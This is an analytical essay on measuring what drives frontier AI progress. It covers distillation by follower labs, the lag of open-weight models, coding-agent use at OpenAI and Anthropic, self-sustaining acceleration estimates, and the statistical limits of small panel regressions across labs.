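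Distillation favours followers more clearly, and Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute required several-fold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons it needed fewer tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Neither example measures training compute directly.

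Reinforcement learning limits how much a follower can save, because the model has to learn from its own attempts at a task. Lambert points out that generating those attempts accounts for most of the cost, and a follower can't replace them with a rival's outputs.

But followers don't match the leaders on release day, so imitation doesn't have to provide the full factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gives it an index score of 148.2. GPT-5 scores 150, and a speculative estimate puts its compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. At 3 to 4.5 points per doubling, that much extra compute should put GPT-5 roughly 10 to 16 points ahead, but it leads by only 1.8. Kimi K2.5 therefore performed as if it had about eight times its compute.

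Kimi K2.5 also came out almost six months after GPT-5. If shared methods improve threefold to tenfold a year, that delay accounts for a factor of 1.7 to 3. The remaining factor of about 2.5 to 5 is within what Ho thinks distillation could provide. Moonshot's own innovations or an overestimate of GPT-5's compute could also explain this remainder.

### A steady lag has two explanations

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Epoch AI considers an open model to have caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If it required the open model to have a higher score, the lag would be six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

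*How far behind are open models* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. The gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. The lag may be longer on private tests because open developers prepare more heavily for public ones. Outside companies that host open models also sometimes run them badly, which could lower the models' private scores.

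Other estimates cover a similar range:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- In cybersecurity, open models were 6–7 months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- A British institute found that the gap for open models had narrowed from 6–10 months in early 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
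- On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

Analysts disagree about how far behind even a single model is. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind and most likely six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had ended the usual gap of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

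If the lag is roughly steady, imitation is one possible reason. For example, a follower that takes six months to collect a leader's outputs and train a model on them will stay about six months behind, however fast the leader advances.

Compute growing at the same rate at both labs would also produce a steady lag. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year at each lab, and the methods they share become three to ten times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold to 50-fold a year, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level in 7 to 10 months. It stays that far behind even without training on rivals' outputs, as long as it learns about new methods as soon as the leader does. Ho leans towards this explanation, guessing that the gap in overall compute hasn't changed much.

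The two explanations predict different lags when one lab's circumstances change. If only the leader's compute starts growing faster, the lag should grow under parallel growth but not under pure imitation. If the leader instead cuts off access to its outputs, the lag should grow under pure imitation but not under parallel growth.

Anthropic may have created such a test. In its October update, it said that new safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A longer lag afterwards would suggest that the data had mattered. But followers can switch teacher models, as Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards hindered it, and they may still have older data. Compute could also change at the same time. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that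 the Chinese lag could reach nine months, and gives both export controls and the crackdown on distillation as reasons.

### Correcting the regression

An analyst could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but would have to decide how much of it to count. Adding all of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ operations to the 1.5B Qwen student would make that student look extremely inefficient. Counting only the compute that produced the training text would make it look too efficient. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model of R1's size needs 3 × 10²² operations to write 400 billion tokens, less than 1% of R1's training compute.

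The regression could instead estimate a separate coefficient for the teacher's compute. This requires knowing which model each follower learned from. Researchers have tried to identify teachers through the phrases that models overuse, and the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence. Developers also rarely publish how much compute they used to train the teachers. If every follower learned from the same model in the same year, the regression could not separate the teacher's contribution from the period effect.

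Labs further behind the frontier have more to copy, so a regression can use each lab's distance from the frontier at the start of the period to account for imitation without identifying teachers. But labs with little compute also tend to be further behind, so the regression could attribute some of compute's effect to distance. Measurement error can also make a lab appear to catch up when it hasn't. If a lab's score is 3 points too low one year and correct the next, its measured gain is 3 points too high, and the regression could attribute this to imitation. A lab at the frontier may still have learned from others, because a student model can overtake its teacher. According to Lambert, a version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once led the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

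Dropping followers removes the bias they introduce but leaves only a few leading labs, whose compute grew at similar rates in 2025. It also discards the open developers, whose training compute is easiest to estimate, and leaves any bias from copying between the leaders. The choice of which labs to drop can also cause bias. If an analyst excludes every lab that performs well with little compute, compute will look important whether or not it is. It would be better to exclude labs based on evidence that they used rivals' outputs, but companies such as Anthropic can report only the copying they detect.

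## AI tool use as an input

Anthropic's researchers work with Claude, including versions the company has not released. In the panel regression, the term U stands for this kind of AI tool use. An analyst could measure U in several ways, but each measure can change even when the amount of useful research stays the same.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff using agents | People who use an agent at all | It stops rising once everyone has one |
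| Tokens or dollars per researcher | Text that models read and write, or its price | Price cuts, or models that write at greater length |
| Agent hours | Time that agents spend running | Slower agents |
| Code written or merged | Lines of code, or AI's share of them | Longer or less useful code |
| Self-reported speed-up | How much faster staff think they work | Poor judgement, or the wording of the question |

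The choice of measure affects the coefficient. Suppose the three-lab example had a fourth lab, D, which gained 2 points more than lab B because it handed more research to agents. D's spending on agents doubled six more times than B's, while its staff reported becoming twice as fast. The coefficient is then a third of a point per doubling of spending, or 2 points per doubling of speed. Either is usable, but only if every lab in the panel reports the same measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that frontier developers don't. It is also unclear which of their statistics matter most.

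### Dollars and hours at OpenAI

The most detailed account of AI tool use is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

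The median understates total use. If the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940. Two labs with the same median could therefore differ widely in total use, which is better suited than the median to a regression on a lab's capability. The Rundown AI adds that list prices don't show what OpenAI pays to run the agents.

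OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one. The ratio measures running time, so it rises if an agent takes twice as long to do the same task.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson analysed dollar figures for Epoch AI and estimated the growth rate using breakpoint fits, which let the rate change partway through the data. Doubling every month for a year would multiply use by 4,096, so this pace can't last long. Growth may already have slowed. Three monthly doublings would have taken the 90th percentile from $7,000 a day in August to $56,000 in November, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that month that OpenAI's top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

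These agents' success rates rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. By November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

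A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists agent use as an input and lines of code as an output. Human staff write some of the code, so an analyst who used lines of code to measure AI tool use in a panel would credit some of the staff's work to agents.

### Code and reported speed-ups at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared code base in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

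Kwa (2026), of METR, nevertheless concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The estimated gain depends heavily on how much code contributes to research. Suppose research output is proportional to code to the power s times other work to the power 1 − s, and other work stays fixed. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8ˢ, which is 2.8 if s is 1/2, 2 if s is 1/3 and 1.5 if s is 1/5. If half of the merged code is useless, the multiplier for s = 1/3 falls from 2 to 1.6.

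Surveys give an even wider range. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026. It compares this with a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 times, a range METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12 times by November.

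In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because its safety rules include a threshold at twice the normal pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is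 plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Google, Meta and the Chinese developers appear to publish nothing comparable about their research staff. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 448*, covers a ByteDance agent that writes CUDA, the code that runs on Nvidia chips, but this is a research result and doesn't show how many of ByteDance's researchers use such agents or how often. In a panel dataset, the column for AI tool use would therefore have figures in dollars and hours for OpenAI, figures on code and speed-ups for Anthropic, and no data for the other developers.

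### From heavier use to faster progress

Suppose an analyst filled in that column and found that the labs with the heaviest agent use had improved fastest. The analyst could conclude that agents caused the progress only if use differed between labs for reasons unrelated to the labs' capability, the effects reached released models within the period studied, and rivals did not share those effects.

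Use of AI agents probably differs between labs, since even within OpenAI the 90th percentile of use is more than ten times the median. Fortune (2026) attributes that gap to a few people who are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more hesitantly. But fast growth makes differences between labs hard to measure. If use doubles every month, a lab that reports its October figures will appear to use agents four times as much as an identical lab that reports its August figures.

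The labs' use of AI tools also has to grow by different amounts, because the period effect absorbs any gain that they all share. If growth differs only slightly between labs, the regression estimates the coefficient for AI tools from those small differences. The estimate could easily be close to zero even if agents were the main cause of the industry's progress.

The argument fails most clearly on why labs use agents. The labs that are already ahead have the best agents, and people use a tool more when it works better. At Anthropic, the amount of merged code rose each time Claude became more capable. The Rundown AI describes early access to powerful models and large budgets for running them as possible advantages of frontier labs. Money strengthens the link between agent use and being ahead, because a lab that can afford more agents can usually afford more experiments too.

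Capability could therefore produce the whole correlation. Even if agents contributed nothing to research, Lab A might discover a better training method and gain 4 points more than its rivals. Its researchers might like the new model so much that they double their use of agents relative to other labs. The regression would then attribute the 4 points to the doubling. The developer effect wouldn't correct this, because A's lead and its use both grew during the panel. Regressing this year's gain on last year's use would exclude this simple case, but a lab whose methods had been improving for several years would still have had both better models and heavier use the year before.

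The effects of AI tool use are slow to appear in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included, and a panel of public scores leaves them out.

Even a public model reflects research from months earlier. If AI tool use has doubled every month and the research was done six months before release, the use that shaped a model released today was a sixty-fourth of current use. The developer effect can account for this delay only if use grows steadily. Growth in use at OpenAI was far from steady, since its median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026.

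Rivals also share the gains, because a method that an agent helped to find can spread through papers, new hires and model outputs like any other method. Anthropic evidently expects this, since it told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals can also use the same tools, as Z.ai did when it used Claude to clean up its text data.

These failures bias the estimate in different directions. If better models cause heavier use, the regression overstates how useful agents are. Unreleased models and gains that spread to rivals tend to make it understate their usefulness. Without knowing the size of each effect, an analyst can't treat the coefficient as either an upper or a lower limit.

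### Counting the same work twice

Agents run on chips that a lab may already count as research compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The current share could still be anything from trivial to most of the total.

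Suppose a lab moves 10 of its 100 units of research compute from experiments to agents. Its recorded research compute stays the same. If the agents add 3 points and the lost experiments would have added 1, a regression that includes both research compute and AI tool use attributes 2 points to the agents. That is the right number for a lab deciding how to divide its existing chips. A lab that buys 10 extra units for agents gains all 3 points, and the regression splits those points between compute and AI tools.

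The trade-off is real because chips freed from one use are soon put to another. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra-class models after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, those models' compute fell by 59% over the following week, but other models used about 85% of the freed compute.

Headcount can also understate a lab's labour when its researchers use agents. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, 100 researchers use 310 agent-workdays each workday. If an agent-hour is worth a human hour, the lab has the labour of 410 people, about two doublings more than its headcount. If an agent-hour is worth a tenth of a human hour, the lab has the labour of 131 people, or 0.4 doublings more. An analyst who adds agent hours to staff and then includes AI tool use as a separate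 input counts the same work twice.

Leaving agent hours out of the staff figure doesn't fully separate the contribution of staff from that of agents. If each new recruit uses as many agents as existing staff, doubling the headcount doubles the number of agents while use per researcher stays the same, so the staff coefficient includes the agents' contribution. A staff coefficient estimated on data from 2023, before coding agents were common, would therefore describe a different input from one estimated on data from 2026.

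If labs buy more chips for researchers whom AI has made faster, as Tadepalli argues, then compute is also partly a result of AI tool use. A regression that holds compute fixed leaves out this benefit of agents. If compute is omitted instead, the estimated effect of agents includes the effect of chips the lab would have bought anyway. At OpenAI, for example, experiments per researcher reached a record in August as use of agents rose, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

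Cunningham and colleagues divide research effort into human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running agents, so that each chip counts toward only one input. They found no data on how much labs spend on running agents for research.

### Whether each gain can produce the next

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to ask whether AI progress could already be speeding itself up. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would keep growing faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when:

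r × e × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, or growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. The quantity of interest, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI, and k is the number of ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

They set r at 1, because both appeared to triple each year. They use 6.5 for k, the slope of the index on training compute, assuming that better methods raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute. The condition becomes e > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better must raise research effort by about 15%. That extra effort improves efficiency by about 15%, which is just enough to gain another point.

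To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave no clear speed-up at that time and take the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's later survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gives:

4^(1/16) = e^(ln 4 / 16) = e^0.087 ≈ 1.09

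Each point was equivalent to about 9% more research effort, which is below the threshold. A fourfold speed-up would reach the threshold only if it had come from 9 points or fewer.

The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also applies to human tasks, while research effort includes experiments that agents can't replace. The survey was published with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point capability gain is measured up to Opus 4.8, so the speed-up and the gain may not be for the same model. The 9% figure is an average, and the authors expect the value of each point to have risen, so the latest points may have been worth more.

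The threshold is no firmer than the 9%. This table changes one assumption at a time, using figures from earlier sections.

| Assumption | Extra effort needed per point | Extra effort implied per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| A doubling of efficiency adds 3 points, as a doubling of compute did within the Llama family | 23% | 9% |
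| Staff account for 40% of research effort | 15% | 3.5% |

Epoch AI estimates tenfold growth for all stages of training, and using that figure reverses the conclusion. But the recent surge in compute for agents means research effort has probably grown more than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer an estimate based on spending, using the rule that an input's share of cost equals its elasticity. Older estimates imply that one index point is worth as much to a lab as 16% to 35% more compute for running agents. For a point to raise total research effort by 15%, agents would have to account for at least half of all R&D spending, and at the 16% end of the range even the entire budget would not be enough. They think agents' share is still low, so labs are much further from the threshold by this method than by the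 staff survey.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model and gives more even odds, with a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Its central estimate for the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A return below 1 rules out such an acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that in November 2026 AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. They based this on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They did not compare labs or measure AI tool use.

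The public version of METR's finding rests mainly on Anthropic's internal capability index. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that the index's growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29 after October 2025. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, an increase of 0.9. Adding 80% of that increase, or 0.72, to the original pace of 1 gives 1.72.

This result is uncertain because both of the numbers used to calculate it are uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI's share stayed at 80%, its contribution would range from 1.2 to 2.6 times. When METR included other developers' models, its total fell to 1.4 times, which would make AI's contribution 1.3 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores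 may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Anthropic's redactions make the 80% figure harder to check, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, its contribution falls below 1.45 times.

Lifland and colleagues used the estimate to filter their forecasting model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about this much. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. They concluded that the model had predicted progress that was too slow, and moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The low probability of such a speed-up under the model is also a reason to doubt METR's guess.

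A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra starts from METR's finding that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and infers that better methods must account for all of it. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold. If training compute keeps growing at that rate, efficiency must improve 2.7 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. This is close to the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra considers reasonable.

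Researchers are also only one input to better methods. If their labour matters as much as compute for experiments, and that compute grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra estimates that increase in labour at 4 to 9 times, a range that reflects uncertainty about the speed-up. The figure might be about 10 times today, because ideas get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement depends on giving labour and compute equal weight.

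If the staff reports are right, speed-ups at Anthropic tripled between April and November. In that time the index rose by about 11 points at the public frontier's recent pace of 19 points a year, or about 17 points at METR's figure of 29 a year for Anthropic. The speed-up therefore grew by about 10% per point in the first case and 7% in the second. Both rates are below the 15% in Cunningham and colleagues' original calculation, but the 10% rate exceeds the 7% that would be enough if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

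## How precisely a small panel can measure contributions, and which designs do better

Most estimates of what AI tools contribute are based on one company, Anthropic. Comparing more developers would help, but only about four to fifteen are close enough to the frontier to include. Even with perfect data, a panel this small limits how well a regression can separate the contributions of compute, staff and AI tools.

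### Why more models don't add labs

Models from one lab share staff, data and code, so predictions of their scores tend to err in the same direction. If a lab has unusually good training data, most of its models that year will score higher than expected from their compute. Statisticians call a group of related observations like this a cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) treats the cluster, rather than the single observation, as the basic unit of evidence.

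Suppose each lab releases M models in a year, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. For an input such as staff, which is the same for all of a lab's models that year, the usual calculation understates the variance of the estimate by a factor of:

1 + (M − 1)ρ

If eight labs release ten models each and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 80 models carry as much information as 14.5 independent ones. With 100 models each, the factor is 50.5 and the 800 models are equivalent to 15.8 independent ones, so the extra 720 models add little more than one independent observation. Developer effects remove only the part of the shared error that stays constant.

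Clustered standard errors allow for these shared errors. With one input, the estimated variance of its coefficient is:

Σ_g (Σᵢ xᵢeᵢ)² / (Σ xᵢ²)²

Here e is a model's residual, its actual score minus its predicted score, and x is the part of the input that the other terms in the regression don't predict. The inner sum in the numerator covers the models of one lab, g, and the outer sum covers the labs. Adding within each lab before squaring lets errors in the same direction reinforce each other.

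With four to fifteen labs, this variance is an average of very few squared totals. It also tends to be too low, because fitting the regression makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. The problem is worst when only one lab has adopted a practice, such as letting agents run experiments unattended. The regression then fits that lab so closely that its residuals sum to zero, and the standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more.

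Analysts partly compensate for having few labs by using wider intervals. In a large sample, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The usual adjustment raises this to 2.14 for fifteen labs, 2.36 for eight and 3.18 for four. Whitfill and Wu had four labs. Their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 2.58, has an interval of 1.5 to 3.7 with the adjustment and 1.9 to 3.3 without it.

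MacKinnon and colleagues warn that even the adjusted intervals are often far too narrow when there are few clusters, and that no number of clusters is always enough. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) found the same problem with 40 clusters. In 30 simulations of firms adopting AI, a clustered test at the 5% level produced six false positives, when one or two would be expected.

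All these methods also assume that clusters are independent. Labs that copy each other's methods or train on each other's outputs violate that assumption, and clustering by lab doesn't correct for the resulting dependence between labs.

### Tests for a handful of labs

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the textbook critical value with one simulated from the data. To test whether AI tool use matters, the analyst refits the regression with its effect set to zero and keeps the residuals. For each lab, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its residuals. The analyst then adds the residuals back to the predicted scores, runs the full regression again and records the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated t-statistics larger than the real one.

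With eight labs there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, but with four there are only 16. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the t-statistic unchanged, so four labs give eight distinct results. Drawing from six possible multipliers instead of two increases the number of combinations without adding information about the labs.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as a routine check. It sometimes works well with very few clusters, but *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that this requires the clusters to be very similar, which AI labs are not. If only one or two labs have adopted a practice, the bootstrap can also err in the opposite direction from clustered standard errors, almost never detecting an effect.

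Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, describe a test that doesn't need similar clusters. It estimates the effect separately in each cluster, then compares the average estimate with the averages obtained by reversing the signs of some estimates. Five clusters are enough for a test at the 10% level and six for one at 5%. But if each lab is a cluster, each estimate comes from one lab's history, which isn't enough to separate the effect of that lab's inputs from progress common to all labs. The estimated effect of staff could be positive in every lab simply because staff and capability both rose over time.

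A permutation test instead compares two groups, such as heavy and light users of agents. The analyst calculates the difference between their average gains, then recalculates it for every other way of dividing the same labs. Eight labs can form two groups of four in 70 ways. If all labs' gains were equally variable, the actual division would have a one in 70 chance of producing the largest difference by luck. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (Hagemann, 2019) shows that when variability may differ between labs, two groups of four allow only a one-sided test at the 10% level. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs six labs in each group.

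These tests measure uncertainty more accurately, but they don't remove bias. If labs with better methods chose to use more agents, a permutation test could correctly detect a difference between the groups even though the agents didn't cause it.

### When compute and staff grow together

Labs that buy more chips usually hire more people too. If growth in compute and growth in staff have a correlation of r after the regression removes the developer and period effects, the variance of each coefficient rises by a factor of:

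1 / (1 − r²)

When two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimated effect is 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, times what it would be if the inputs were unrelated, so each standard error is 3.2 times as large. A standard error of 1 point per doubling would become 3.2 points, and a true effect of 4.5 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Restoring the lost precision would take about ten times as many labs.

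The same data can still measure the combined effect of the two inputs. If both inputs vary equally, the standard error is about 1 point for the effect of doubling both compute and staff, but 6.3 points for the difference between their effects. A panel like this could show that a lab gains about 6 points by doubling both, without showing whether the gain came from compute or staff.

### What eight labs could detect

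A minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would probably find. For AI tool use, a simple calculation needs these assumptions:

- Eight labs report their changes over one year, and the regression estimates a common gain and the effects of compute, staff and AI tool use.
- Every lab measures its inputs perfectly and in the same way.
- Each doubling of AI tool use adds the same number of points at every lab, and no lab's work affects another's results.
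- Unexplained gains are independent, normally distributed and unrelated to the inputs, with a standard deviation of 3 points.
- Growth in AI tool use has a standard deviation of one doubling across labs, and growth in compute and staff explains half of this variation.
- The analyst uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

The standard error is then 3 / √(7 × 0.5), or 1.6 points per doubling. Eight labs minus four unknowns leaves four degrees of freedom, so the minimum detectable effect is about 2.78 + 0.94 = 3.7 standard errors, or about 6 points per doubling.

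That is large compared with existing estimates. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times its historical rate, which would add about 10.5 points a year to a historical 15. If AI tool use doubled six times in that year, each doubling added less than 2 points. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum detectable effect (points per doubling) |
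|---|---|
| Original calculation | 6.0 |
| Compute and staff explain none of the variation in AI tool use | 4.2 |
| Compute and staff explain 90% of it | 13.3 |
| Sixteen labs | 3.3 |
| Growth in AI tool use varies by three doublings | 2.0 |

Large differences in how fast labs adopt agents would therefore improve precision more than doubling the number of labs would. But the assumed 3 points of unexplained variation may be too low, since the choice of release date alone can move a 9-point gain from one quarter to the next.

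### Better models attract money, chips and staff

A lab with a strong model earns more revenue and raises money more easily, then spends some of it on the inputs that the regression is supposed to evaluate. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models and consider it self-evident that it already operates within individual companies. In a simple version, Y is capability, C is the number of doublings of compute, and u and v are everything else that affects each of them:

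Y = bC + u

C = dY + v

If u and v are unrelated, a regression of capability on compute tends towards:

(b × var(v) + d × var(u)) / (var(v) + d² × var(u))

Suppose each extra point of capability brings a lab 0.1 more doublings of compute, and the standard deviations of u and v are 3 points and 0.5 doublings. If a doubling of compute actually adds 4.5 points, the regression estimates 6.0 points. If compute had no effect, the regression would still estimate 2.6 points.

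Using last year's compute doesn't fully rule out reverse causation. Labs rely heavily on outside investors, who pay for chips because they expect good models later. If investors correctly predict which lab will improve, that lab gets the money before it makes the improvements that attracted it.

### Looking for outside events

An outside event can serve as an instrument for an input only if it is unrelated to a lab's hidden quality and affects capability through that input alone. If a chance delay leaves a lab with half a doubling less compute and its next model scores 2 points lower as a result, the estimated effect of a doubling is 2 / 0.5, or 4 points. Separating the effects of compute, staff and AI tools would require at least three instruments, one for each.

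US export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, but they also give those labs a stronger reason to look for methods that save compute, which would make compute seem less important. American companies' crackdown on distillation overlaps with the controls and could lower Chinese labs' scores even if their compute stayed the same. The controls apply to all Chinese labs at once, so they provide one comparison between two groups rather than a separate test for each lab.

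Delayed data centres are more promising, because a planning dispute or a late power connection has little to do with a lab's training methods. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. An analyst would need to know which labs had planned to use the sites and how much research compute they lost. A lab that rented other chips instead would lose little compute. If a lab cut service to customers, it might lose revenue and hire fewer researchers, so the delay would also affect capability through staff.

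Chip allocations could serve as an instrument if a supplier followed a queue or a formula fixed in advance. But a supplier short of chips has good reason to favour the customers it expects to grow fastest. Allocations would then depend on the labs' prospects, which is the problem an instrument is meant to avoid.

Local wages, which Whitfill and Wu used as an instrument for relative prices, are a poor instrument for staff in a regression on capability. High pay attracts better researchers to an area, where they exchange ideas, so wages can affect capability without changing headcount. Successful AI labs also raise local wages. OpenAI and Anthropic hire in the same region, so wages there can't explain much of the difference between them.

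A valid instrument is of little use if it barely changes the input. In Agyekum's simulation, moving from the second-highest to the highest group of firms by exposure to AI raised adoption only from 70% to 77%. The estimated gain from adoption had a standard error above 0.6, while the true average gain was about 0.08. Having few clusters makes inference even less reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues decline to make recommendations for instruments with clustered data, but *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) develops a method for this case. Of the four candidate instruments, only data-centre delays seem worth pursuing. They would probably give a wide interval, and only for compute's contribution.

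### Bounds and studies inside a lab

Sometimes a range is enough. Suppose a panel finds that doubling compute and staff together adds 6 points but can't separate their effects. The slope within model families suggests that doubling compute adds about 3 points, while the slope across all models suggests 4.5. If the true value lies between them, doubling staff adds 1.5 to 3 points, before allowing for error in the 6-point total. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation on self-sustaining acceleration is also partly a bound, because even a speed-up that was probably exaggerated fell below their threshold. The reliability of such bounds depends on the assumption behind each end.

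Before-and-after studies within a lab avoid differences in how companies count staff or compute. An analyst could follow the same teams before and after they receive a new agent, measuring outcomes such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If every team receives the agent at once, the analyst can't separate its effect from that of any other change that month. Giving it to teams on different dates would help, especially if the order is random.

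Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning labour and compute to teams, which deals with both reverse causation and collinearity. They propose using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. A lab could divide its teams into four equal groups, one for each combination of normal or doubled compute and normal or doubled agent budget. The two inputs would then be uncorrelated by design, and every team would help measure the effects of both.

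If output varies between teams with a standard deviation of 50%, detecting a 25% gain from either input would still take about 126 teams, with the same 5% test and 80% chance of detection. If each team's past output predicts three-quarters of that variation, about 32 are enough. Finding out whether agents are more useful to teams with more compute takes four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

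Experiments also have limits. Teams share code and discoveries, so the comparison group may benefit too. A team's gain over three months may not carry over to the lab's next model, and the result applies only to that lab's current mix of inputs. Even so, a trial with a few dozen teams would give better evidence on AI tools than a regression across eight companies.

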